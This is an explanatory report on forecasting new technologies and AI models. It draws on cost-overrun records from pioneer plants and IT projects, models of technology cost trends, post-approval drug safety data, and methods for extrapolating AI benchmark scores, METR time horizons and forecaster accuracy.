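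| When engineers made the estimate | Accuracy they usually assumed | Average estimate as a share of actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| During early research | ±40% | 49% |
| With the project defined | ±20% | 78% |
| With the engineering partly done | ±10% | 83% |
| With the engineering nearly done | ±5% | 93% |

Cost estimates were too low on average at every stage, and the earliest were about half the actual cost, although the usual assumption was that an estimate was as likely to be too high as too low. The researchers removed the effects of bad luck (inflation, regulations and strikes), which had accounted for only about a quarter of the total shortfall.

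The best single measure of novelty was the share of the estimated cost going to technology unproven in commercial use. For every 10 percentage points that this share rose, the ratio of estimated to actual cost fell by about 3 points. The researchers' equation also accounts for the plant's complexity, trouble with impurities, how detailed the estimate was, and how well the engineers had defined the site and design.

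For a plant that is average in all those other respects and has an estimated cost of $100 million, the equation predicts an actual cost of about $112 million if all the technology is proven and about $134 million if half of it is not. If the process is also still in the research stage and the project is poorly defined (7 on a scale from 2 to 8), the prediction rises to about $220 million. Engineers can't price parts they don't yet know they need. Fixing a problem usually means adding a cleaning unit or using a more expensive alloy, so surprises nearly always raise the cost.

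The equation accounts for 83% of the variation in the ratios, but it would probably do worse on new plants. The researchers chose its variables after trying many others on the same data, and the data often included several estimates from the same plant. Company engineers also rated the trouble with impurities after the plants were built, when they presumably knew how the projects had turned out.

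New plants also produced less than planned. Companies typically assumed that a plant would produce 85% to 95% of its design capacity. The 43 plants with data averaged 72% in the second half-year after start-up, and 22 of them fell short of 85%. The nine plants with no new process steps averaged 94%, while the rest averaged 66%.

The number of new steps predicted output better than their share of the cost did. Each new step lowered output by about 10% of design capacity, other things being equal. The steps in such a plant run in a continuous chain, so the failure of one cheap part can stop everything. Output was also higher where engineers had calculated the flows of heat and material from measurements at earlier plants instead of from theory. Basing all of the flows on measurements, rather than none, added about 33 percentage points.

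### Projects that seem unique

Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor emeritus at Oxford, has collected a much larger record of projects. He told CleanTechnica (2024) that his group needed five years to assemble its first 258 projects, published in 2002, and that it now has more than 16,000. Only 8.5% of projects finished both on budget and on time, according to figures in strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*

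Average cost overruns vary widely by technology. *How big energy projects get done*, a post on an investors' forum, lists Flyvbjerg's figures for average cost overruns, which are 120% for nuclear plants, 75% for hydroelectric dams, 13% for wind power and 1% for solar power. The post attributes much of the difference to modularity. A solar farm consists of many identical panels, whereas each nuclear plant has its own complicated design. The data include only completed projects, so they omit those that went so badly that the owners abandoned them.

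Boston University researchers found similar results. The average energy project in their study cost 40% more than expected, and the average nuclear plant cost 102.5% more. Solar again performed best, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025).

Software is more like AI than power plants are, and its cost overruns have the most extreme distribution of the 23 project types compared in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026). For each type, the paper fitted a curve in which the chance of an overrun larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x^α, so a small α means that huge overruns are relatively common. Information technology (IT) was the only type with an α of 1 or less.

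With α equal to 1, overruns ten times as large are a tenth as common. Overruns between 1,000% and 10,000% then add as much to the average as those between 100% and 1,000%, and so does each larger tenfold range. The average therefore never settles, however many projects the researchers add. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) concludes that an average overrun for IT projects does not exist. Real overruns have a limit, because companies run out of money or cancel the project, so this can't be literally true. But it does mean that moving an estimate toward the class average is unsafe when one or two disasters determine that average. The median and the worst 5% or 10% of cases are more useful.

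Managers often reject such comparisons because they think their own project is unique. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. Each additional point was associated with a cost overrun about 5 percentage points higher. The researchers then looked for precedents for the 59 projects rated 7 or more and found one for each, in the same organization or industry. One manager had given a 10 to the first Czech installation of a standard warehouse program that the company had already installed in nearly 1,000 other places.

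Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that believing a project is unique causes overruns, because managers who believe this don't learn from others. The data don't establish that cause, because a manager whose project is already in trouble has a reason to call it unique, and the article doesn't report when the managers gave their ratings.

This finding is compatible with RAND's. Merrow and colleagues found that real novelty raises costs, but they could predict the size of the increase from other novel plants. A new technology therefore still belongs in a class with other new technologies. Sweden's government used a class of past projects in 2004, when it needed to estimate the cost of decommissioning its nuclear plants and no country had a comparable program. An official proposed using the cost overruns of roads, bridges, tunnels and rail lines as a minimum, and raising the estimate as better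 information came in.

### Extrapolating the rate of improvement

Forecasts of how fast a technology will improve fail in another way. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested the simplest method, which assumes costs will keep falling at their past average rate.

Their model is called a random walk with drift. Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year it changes by a fixed amount d, the drift, plus a random shock n:

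y(this year) = y(last year) + d + n

The shocks have a standard deviation of K, and their effects are permanent. If a lucky year lowers the cost, the next year's change starts from that lower level. Forecasters using the older approach fit a straight line through the data and expect the cost to return to it after a shock, so they are too confident about the distant future.

A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes estimates the drift by their average and extends it h years ahead. The error has two parts. The future shocks add up, which contributes hK² to the variance. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster multiplies that mistake by h, which contributes h²K²/m. Together,

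Variance of the error = K² × (h + h²/m)

With five past changes, the results are:

| Years ahead | Typical error, in multiples of K | Share of the variance due to a wrong drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 17% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 50% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 67% |
| 20 | 10.0 | 80% |

Even a perfect estimate of the trend would do little to improve a one-year forecast, because most of the error comes from that year's shock. When a forecast covers more years than the data do, the main risk is that the estimated trend is wrong.

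Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, for costs that were already known. The forecasts looked up to 20 years ahead and covered 53 technologies, including transistors, polystyrene and beer. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because good and bad years come in runs. The researchers got a close match when they assumed that 63% of each year's shock recurs in the following year.

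The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted. However, these results make the method look better than it is, because the researchers started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known to exclude it.

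Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, K rose by about three quarters of a point for each extra point of yearly improvement. A forecaster who applies the narrow error range of a slowly improving technology to a fast-improving one will be overconfident.

Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly price changes for solar modules. Prices fell by about 10% a year, with a K of 0.15. From a 2013 price of 82 cents per watt of capacity, their central forecast for 2030 works out at about 15 cents, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.20. They put the chance that prices would not fall at about 5%. If their formula had ignored the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs, it would have given about 1%.

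Some forecasters relate cost to experience instead of time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this method with time-based forecasting and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

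### Too optimistic and too pessimistic at once

Solar power is the standard example of experts underestimating a technology's progress. A small error in the yearly rate of decline compounds into a large error in the price. If a price falls by 10% a year for 33 years, it ends at 3% of where it started. A forecaster who expected 5% a year would have predicted 18%, about six times the actual price.

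Overly optimistic forecasts are just as well documented. Farmer and Lafond cite a finding that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Not all experts were wrong about solar power, either. In one survey that Farmer and Lafond checked, the experts' ranges looked narrow, but in another, the experts' probabilities of very cheap modules in 2030 were broadly similar to Farmer and Lafond's.

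Forecasts can be too optimistic about a project's budget and too pessimistic about the long-run cost of the technology it uses. Suppose a company budgets $100 million for the first plant of a new kind and spends $150 million. Each later plant costs 15% less than the one before, so the eleventh costs about $30 million. A skeptic who had seen the first overrun and expected savings of only 5% per plant would have predicted about $90 million for the eleventh. Merrow and colleagues make the related point that a pioneer plant can perform badly and still pay off if the plants that follow it work well.

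Forecasters also have different incentives. Merrow and colleagues report that plant owners distrusted cost estimates from the developers of a process, who were trying to sell it. Nobody benefits in the same way from a high estimate of what solar panels will cost in 20 years. The more likely mistake there is underestimating how much small yearly improvements compound.

AI forecasts can also be wrong in either direction. The survey panel underestimated AI companies' 2025 revenue by almost half, but its pessimism about an industry is no reason to think that a developer's launch plan is too cautious.

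### Dangers found after approval

New medicines are a closer match for AI misbehavior after release, because companies test them extensively and regulators keep monitoring them after approval. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments first tested on rodents, cites earlier findings that about a third of the new medicines approved in the US from 2001 to 2010 later needed significant safety action. The most common action was a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

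The problems took years to appear. According to the same review, a new medicine had about a 20% chance of getting a new boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years, and only half of the new boxed warnings came in the first seven years. Declaring a medicine safe after two years without problems would often have been premature.

Medicines approved on less evidence tend to have more problems. The US Food and Drug Administration's faster approval routes often allow fewer and shorter trials. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* cites studies that associate faster approval with more safety events. According to the review of rodent-tested treatments, medicines approved through accelerated routes were 3.5 times as likely to get a boxed warning. Shorter testing may not be the only cause, since these routes are meant for serious diseases, whose treatments are often harsh.

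*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved in this way from 2011 to 2020. The base rate depends heavily on what counts as a safety event:

| Event after approval | Drugs | Share of the 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Any safety action | 36 | 69.2% |
| New warning or precaution | 33 | 63.5% |
| New boxed warning | 6 | 11.5% |
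| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 2 | 3.8% |

A forecaster could truthfully say that most of these drugs had safety problems, or that very few had problems serious enough for withdrawal. Forecasters of AI models must also choose how serious a problem has to be to count, since an "incident" could be anything from an added usage warning to a recall.

Among the 36 drugs that had a safety action, the median time to the first one was 2.2 years. Some drugs approved late in the period may still have their first, so the true median is probably longer.

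Safety actions were more common among drugs that went on to full approval (79%) than among drugs that left the market (55%). This may be because more patients took the successful drugs for longer, which gave doctors more chances to notice harm. But the group was so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. If greater use explains the difference, incident counts will make a popular AI model look worse than an equally safe unpopular one unless they are divided by the amount of use.

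### Where each record fits AI

The pioneer plants are a suitable comparison for questions about whether a new AI product will work as planned at launch and what it will cost its developer. A forecaster can count the parts that nobody has used at scale, such as a new tool, a new kind of memory or a new way for agents to work together, and lower the estimate for each one. RAND's figure of 10 points per new step applies to chemical plants, so only the direction of the adjustment carries over to AI, not its size.

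In the RAND study, Merrow and colleagues found that linking proven steps in new ways did not help to explain poor output. This may not hold for AI agents, which can behave differently in groups than alone.

AI models also differ from pioneer plants in how their faults spread. A fault in a pioneer plant reduces output at that plant alone, and the engineers can correct the design before they build the next one. A new model is copied to every user, so they all get its faults on the same day, though the developer can also send them all a correction at once.

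Farmer and Lafond's record applies to questions about capability and price, which a forecaster answers by extending the trend in earlier models. A forecaster can count both the forecast horizon and the length of the past data in releases instead of years, if releases are roughly evenly spaced. The main worry should then be an unusual jump or stall for the next model, and an error in the trend itself for models several releases away. The method works less well when the unit of measurement changes. Dollars per watt mean much the same in 1980 and 2013, but AI developers keep replacing tests that have become too easy for their models.

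Medicines are a useful comparison for forecasting whether people will discover a serious problem after release. But a model, unlike a pill, may change so soon after release that the observed record belongs to a version that no longer exists. Drug regulators also have established ways to collect reports of harm and act on them. Where AI has no equivalent, a model may have no recorded incidents because nobody has monitored it.

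The delays observed for medicines shouldn't be applied to AI, because a popular model reaches millions of people within days. Suppose a fault typically comes to light after 10 million conversations. That takes almost three years at 10,000 conversations a day, but only ten days at a million a day. For faults of this kind, forecasters should count conversations or tasks instead of months. Other harms take time however much people use the model. Users may take months to become dependent on a chatbot, and criminals may take as long to learn what a new model can do for them.

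## Extrapolating a new model's capabilities from earlier models

Farmer and Lafond extrapolated one series at a time, such as the price of solar modules. A forecaster of AI capability first has to choose what to extrapolate from. Developers can start from how much computation they plan to use for training. Outsiders rarely know that figure, so they usually start from earlier models' test scores and release dates.

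### From training compute to loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Its loss is the log score of these predictions, so the loss falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that come next.

A scaling law relates the loss to training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form:

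L(C) = c / C^γ + h

Here C is the compute, h is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and c and γ are constants. If γ is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the loss by 11%, and halving that part takes about a million times the compute. A developer can fit the constants to small, cheap models and predict the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it.

A model's pretraining loss is fairly predictable but a poor guide to what the model can do. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites research in which models with nearly identical losses performed quite differently on tasks. The loss averages over all kinds of text, most of which is unrelated to, say, finding a security flaw. Developers also train their models further after pretraining, for example to follow instructions. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive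 Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found that this further training improved results only a little on tests of knowledge but a lot on difficult mathematics.

### Fitting an S-shaped curve to test scores

Forecasters can skip the loss and extend the test scores themselves. A score can't fall below 0 or rise above 100%, so they usually fit an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid:

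Score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

The input x is the release date or the logarithm of training compute, and a and b are constants. The same equation is a straight line if the forecaster plots the log-odds of success instead of the score:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = ax + b

The difference matters most for tests that models have only just begun to pass. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

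Suppose someone had tried to forecast that result in October 2025, knowing the 2.5% and one score from six months earlier. With two invented values for the earlier score, the forecasts for November 2026 are:

| Earlier score | Straight line through the scores | Straight line through the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8% | 16% |
| 0.5% | 6.8% | 47% |

Extending a straight line through earlier models' scores predicts a new model's score badly when the earlier scores are near zero, because a large improvement there adds only a percentage point or two. Going from 0.5% to 2.5% multiplies the odds of success by about five, and the same multiplication would take a model from 20% to 56%.

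Log-odds correct for this, but they also magnify small measurement errors. On a test with 200 projects, a difference of one project changes the score from 0.5% to 1% and the forecast from 16% to 47%.

The two methods also give different forecasts for the following year. Extending a line through the two real scores gives 77%, while extending one through their log-odds gives 94%. The first line passes 100%, the maximum possible score, in the summer of 2028. The second assumes that models will eventually complete every project, which may also be wrong if some projects have faulty instructions. Two points are too few to trust either forecast, especially since Anthropic's table gives only about 21% for two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

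If all the earlier models scored zero, there is no trend to extend on either scale. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) got around this by making the test easier, either by showing models part of a worked solution or by letting a stronger model influence their choice of words. Scores rose smoothly as the amount of help increased, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers could therefore fit one curve to model size and help together, then use it to predict a larger model's score without help.

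One forecasting method, which uses hints, was tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Using models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs, it predicted the score of a model with a thousand times as much compute, 25.9%, to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. However, the larger models already existed, so these predictions were retrospective. The method also needs smaller models trained in the same way as the candidate, which outsiders may not have.

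A harder test of a curve is whether it holds for models released after it was fitted. For each amount of training compute, Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that 98% of openly available models fall below, then checked this curve against models released over the next few months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics, the best scores for a given amount of compute kept rising.

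However, the researchers checked only amounts of compute that both the older and newer models had used. Their result suggests that a curve can stay valid for a few months, but not that it extends to a model larger than any before it.

Not every task follows an S-shaped curve. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), scores level off on some tasks as models grow and get worse on others. A neural network trained on many models' histories predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves.

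### A general capability factor

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 models on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. The main combination, PC-1, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and serves as a measure of general capability. The top three together accounted for about 97%.

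A forecaster can use cheap tests to predict how a new model will do on a test that is slow or expensive to run. The forecaster calculates each earlier model's general capability from the cheap tests, then fits an S-shaped curve that relates capability to success rate on the expensive test. Suppose the curve gives a 50% success rate at a capability of 60, and the log-odds of success rise by 0.1 for each further point. A new model with a capability of 75 then has log-odds of 1.5, which is a predicted success rate of 82%.

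Observational scaling lets forecasters combine data from different developers' models. Within one family of models, capability rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. But some families are much more capable than others at the same compute, so compute alone is a poor basis for comparing families.

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and tested the curves on 30 stronger ones. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 models released since then, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up well on the tasks they examined. They also used weaker models' results to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, but they had very few strong models to check those predictions against.

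Observational scaling suits an evaluator who has a candidate model for only a few days and wants to know how it would do on tasks that take weeks to run. It requires the model's scores on quick tests, so it can't forecast a model that doesn't exist yet.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, looked further ahead by forecasting the general capability as well. They used a straight line to go from a model's release date x to its capability z, and a sigmoid to go from capability to test score:

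z = cx + d

Score = 1 / (1 + e^−(kz + m))

For z they tried both PC-1 and a model's rating on Arena. They also tried training compute in place of the release date. To compare the methods, they repeatedly fitted each one to older models and predicted the scores of the best newer ones, using 38 models in all. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
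|---|---|---|
| Straight to the test score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The release date worked best when combined with a capability measure, probably because it reflects both larger budgets and better training methods. Pimpale and colleagues chose the Arena rating for their real forecasts, since nearly every frontier model had one. In February 2025 they forecast the scores that agents would reach by January 2026. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 show how they did:

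| Test | Forecast with a simple setup | Forecast with the best public setups | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning) | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

With the best setups, the forecast was 6 points too high for software and 16 points too low for hacking, errors similar to the survey panel's. The RE-Bench forecast was far too low, although the actual score covers only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they didn't account for new models that reason at length before answering. That omission would explain why the hacking and RE-Bench forecasts were too low.

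The forecast date for an agent to match the human experts on RE-Bench (a score of 1) was December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. The result fell inside that range, but the range spans almost eight years and so excludes very little.

The gap between the two columns of forecasts also matters when assessing a candidate model, because a tester who works on the setup for only a day may measure much less than the model can do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench Verified problems with a simple setup. Another team, apparently using the same model, got 62.2% with better tools and instructions.

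### METR's time horizon

A test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), has no fixed maximum because it measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then gives each model six tries at every task and fits a curve of this kind:

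P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

Here t is the human time, H is the model's time horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is 50%. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as H.

A 27-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 27 hours. The model itself typically works several times faster than people on tasks it completes. The success rate is an average, and the model's chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, who are slower than those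 who know it well.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record, and every 131 days since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

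If the horizon is now H₀ and doubles every D months, then after m months it will be

H = H₀ × 2^(m/D)

Starting from 27 hours, the forecasts are:

| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November report) | 86 hours | 272 hours |
| 4.3 months (131 days) | 71 hours | 187 hours |
| 7 months (slightly slower than the long-run pace) | 49 hours | 89 hours |

For a model due in six months, the fastest pace gives 1.75 times the slowest. After a year the ratio is about three.

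The starting level is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. For a horizon of 27 hours, that gives a range of 12 to 62 hours. Such an error would matter a lot to a manager deciding whether to give a model a week-long job, but not much to someone betting on METR's next published figure, which would contain the same error.

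Even METR's own staff have found the trend hard to use. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and guessed more than 100 hours instead. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is far closer to the original forecast, although METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is inexact. Cotra had revised the forecast on weak evidence. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the old tests had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time.

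Multiplying task length, measured by how long a human takes, by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who measures the rate of progress while models are moving through the two-to-30-minute range will overestimate later progress.

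Cotra points out that people can usually split a month's work into smaller pieces, which they can't easily do with an hour of debugging. If agents learn to split projects well, a model with an 80-hour horizon might complete much larger ones, and its horizon would no longer indicate where it fails.

The horizon is also a poor guide to performance on work that is hard to check automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

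Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and METR expects horizons to differ by orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the ratio will keep growing, and correcting the METR figure by a fixed ratio won't be enough.

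### Do abilities appear suddenly?

All of these methods assume that earlier models provide some sign of what the next one will do. In 2022, Wei and colleagues argued that this assumption sometimes fails. They described "emergent" abilities, for which smaller models score about as well as chance and larger ones suddenly do much better. A forecaster who saw only the smaller models would have no warning of the jump.

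Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that the way researchers score a test can create a sudden jump in scores as models improve. Suppose an arithmetic problem has a ten-digit answer, and the model gets a point only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 80% accuracy per digit, that rises to 11%, at 90% to 35%, and at 99% to 90%. The score can therefore jump even if accuracy per digit improves gradually.

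All-or-nothing scoring explains many jumps in measured capability, but the jumps can still be dangerous. A hacker who needs ten steps in a row to work gains nothing if only nine do, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters for damage. A forecaster who knows the success rate for each step can still anticipate the jump.

Ruan and colleagues found that apparent jumps can also occur because researchers often have too few models. With only five models spread over a huge range of compute, a steep but smooth curve looks like a sudden jump. Using many more models, they found smooth curves for four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They could often use models that scored only slightly better than chance to predict where scores would rise sharply. Predictions based on compute alone were much worse.

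Even when scores follow a smooth curve, forecasts can be far off where the curve is steep. If a forecast is too low by 1 in log-odds, a model predicted to score 1% will actually score 2.7%, while a model predicted to score 50% will score 73%.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, July 2026) looks for early signs inside a model that a capability will emerge. It studies induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. For example, a model that has seen "A B" learns to predict "B" when "A" appears again. Before models can do this, they develop a component that looks back at the previous token. Howe trained 30 very small models that differed only in their random starting points and recorded when the component and the ability appeared in each.

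The 30 runs formed the component in almost the same order as they gained the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The component typically gave 975 training steps' warning, about 15% of the run. Training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, when the ability was already emerging.

Howe then tested the forecasting rule on new models without changing it further. Its ranges, meant to be right 90% of the time, contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs with a different model design and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. But in a language where the component was useful for another purpose, the component formed in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning induction, so every alarm was false. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early change in the model's behavior.

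A fixed warning time also proved wrong. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, the gap between component and ability more than doubled. The ratio was steadier. The ability typically appeared at about 1.19 times the warning's step, so a warning at step 5,000 would predict the ability around step 5,950. This rule worked in all five runs of a further test.

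None of this shows that anyone can forecast a frontier model's abilities in the same way. Howe's forecasts cover one simple ability in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. Public records of larger models, up to about a billion parameters, show the component forming before the ability, but they can't be used to test the timing rule. A frontier developer typically has only one full training run, whereas Howe used repeated runs to set the rule and found false alarms in runs that were deliberately blocked. The method also works only if researchers already know which component to watch, and they don't for most of the abilities that worry safety teams.

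## How well people, markets and AI systems have forecast new models

Extending a trend always takes judgment, for example about which models to include and whether the next one will break the pattern. Since 2022, researchers have collected such judgments from hundreds of people, and traders have bet money on theirs. Enough of these forecasts can now be checked against outcomes to show some ways they go wrong.

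### A tournament held before ChatGPT

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity and nearer-term events in AI, climate technology and other fields. Some were superforecasters, who had done very well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and others were experts on one of the threats. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

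One of them was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Those forecasts earn these scores (lower is better):

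| Forecast | Probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| Answering 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The experts and superforecasters both did far worse than a guess of 50% would have. The experts had given the outcome an 8.6% chance, almost four times the superforecasters' estimate. But events with an 8.6% chance happen about one time in twelve, so this question alone can't show that the experts were badly calibrated.

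Results were similar on three other AI questions, which covered language models' scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). Superforecasters assigned probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that models reached, and experts assigned 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Across all four questions, superforecasters averaged 9.7% and experts 24.6%. If each figure is the probability of progress at least as fast as what occurred, a calibrated group would average about 50%. However, all four questions depended on the same rapid improvement in AI, so the errors are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones.

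Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters made up for their weaker AI forecasts partly by doing better on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also made the larger error about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. They expected more technological change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

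Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend. A developer short of time could therefore extend the trend and ask several people for forecasts, and would have little reason to rely on the most eminent person.

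The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero. Someone's success at predicting test scores is therefore little help in deciding whether to trust their estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

### What AI enthusiasts expected of 2025

The 421 people in AI Digest's survey were forecasting only a year ahead, and they did much better. The last column of this table shows how often their 80% ranges, which were optional, contained the true value:

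| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

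The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right because it combined two groups whose errors happened to offset each other. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards.

Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some argued that scores usually climb fast once models pass the halfway point, and that developers were working hard on this test in particular. Epoch AI considers these arguments sound and has no firm explanation for why scores stopped near 81%. Its own runs suggest that models could have scored higher, since 87% of the problems were solved by at least one model.

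Of the 906 ranges that people gave for these seven quantities, about 77% contained the outcome, close to the 80% that calibrated forecasters would achieve. (The share for OSWorld may be based on an earlier score of 66.3%, which Epoch AI later corrected.) But seven outcomes is a small sample, and only about a third of respondents gave ranges. Those respondents may have been more careful than the rest.

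The ranges were worst for revenue. Some respondents may have predicted revenue for the whole year instead of the annualized rate at its end, which is higher when a company is growing. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations and found nine that clearly used the annualized rate and only two that clearly used the full year, so this confusion probably explains little of the error.

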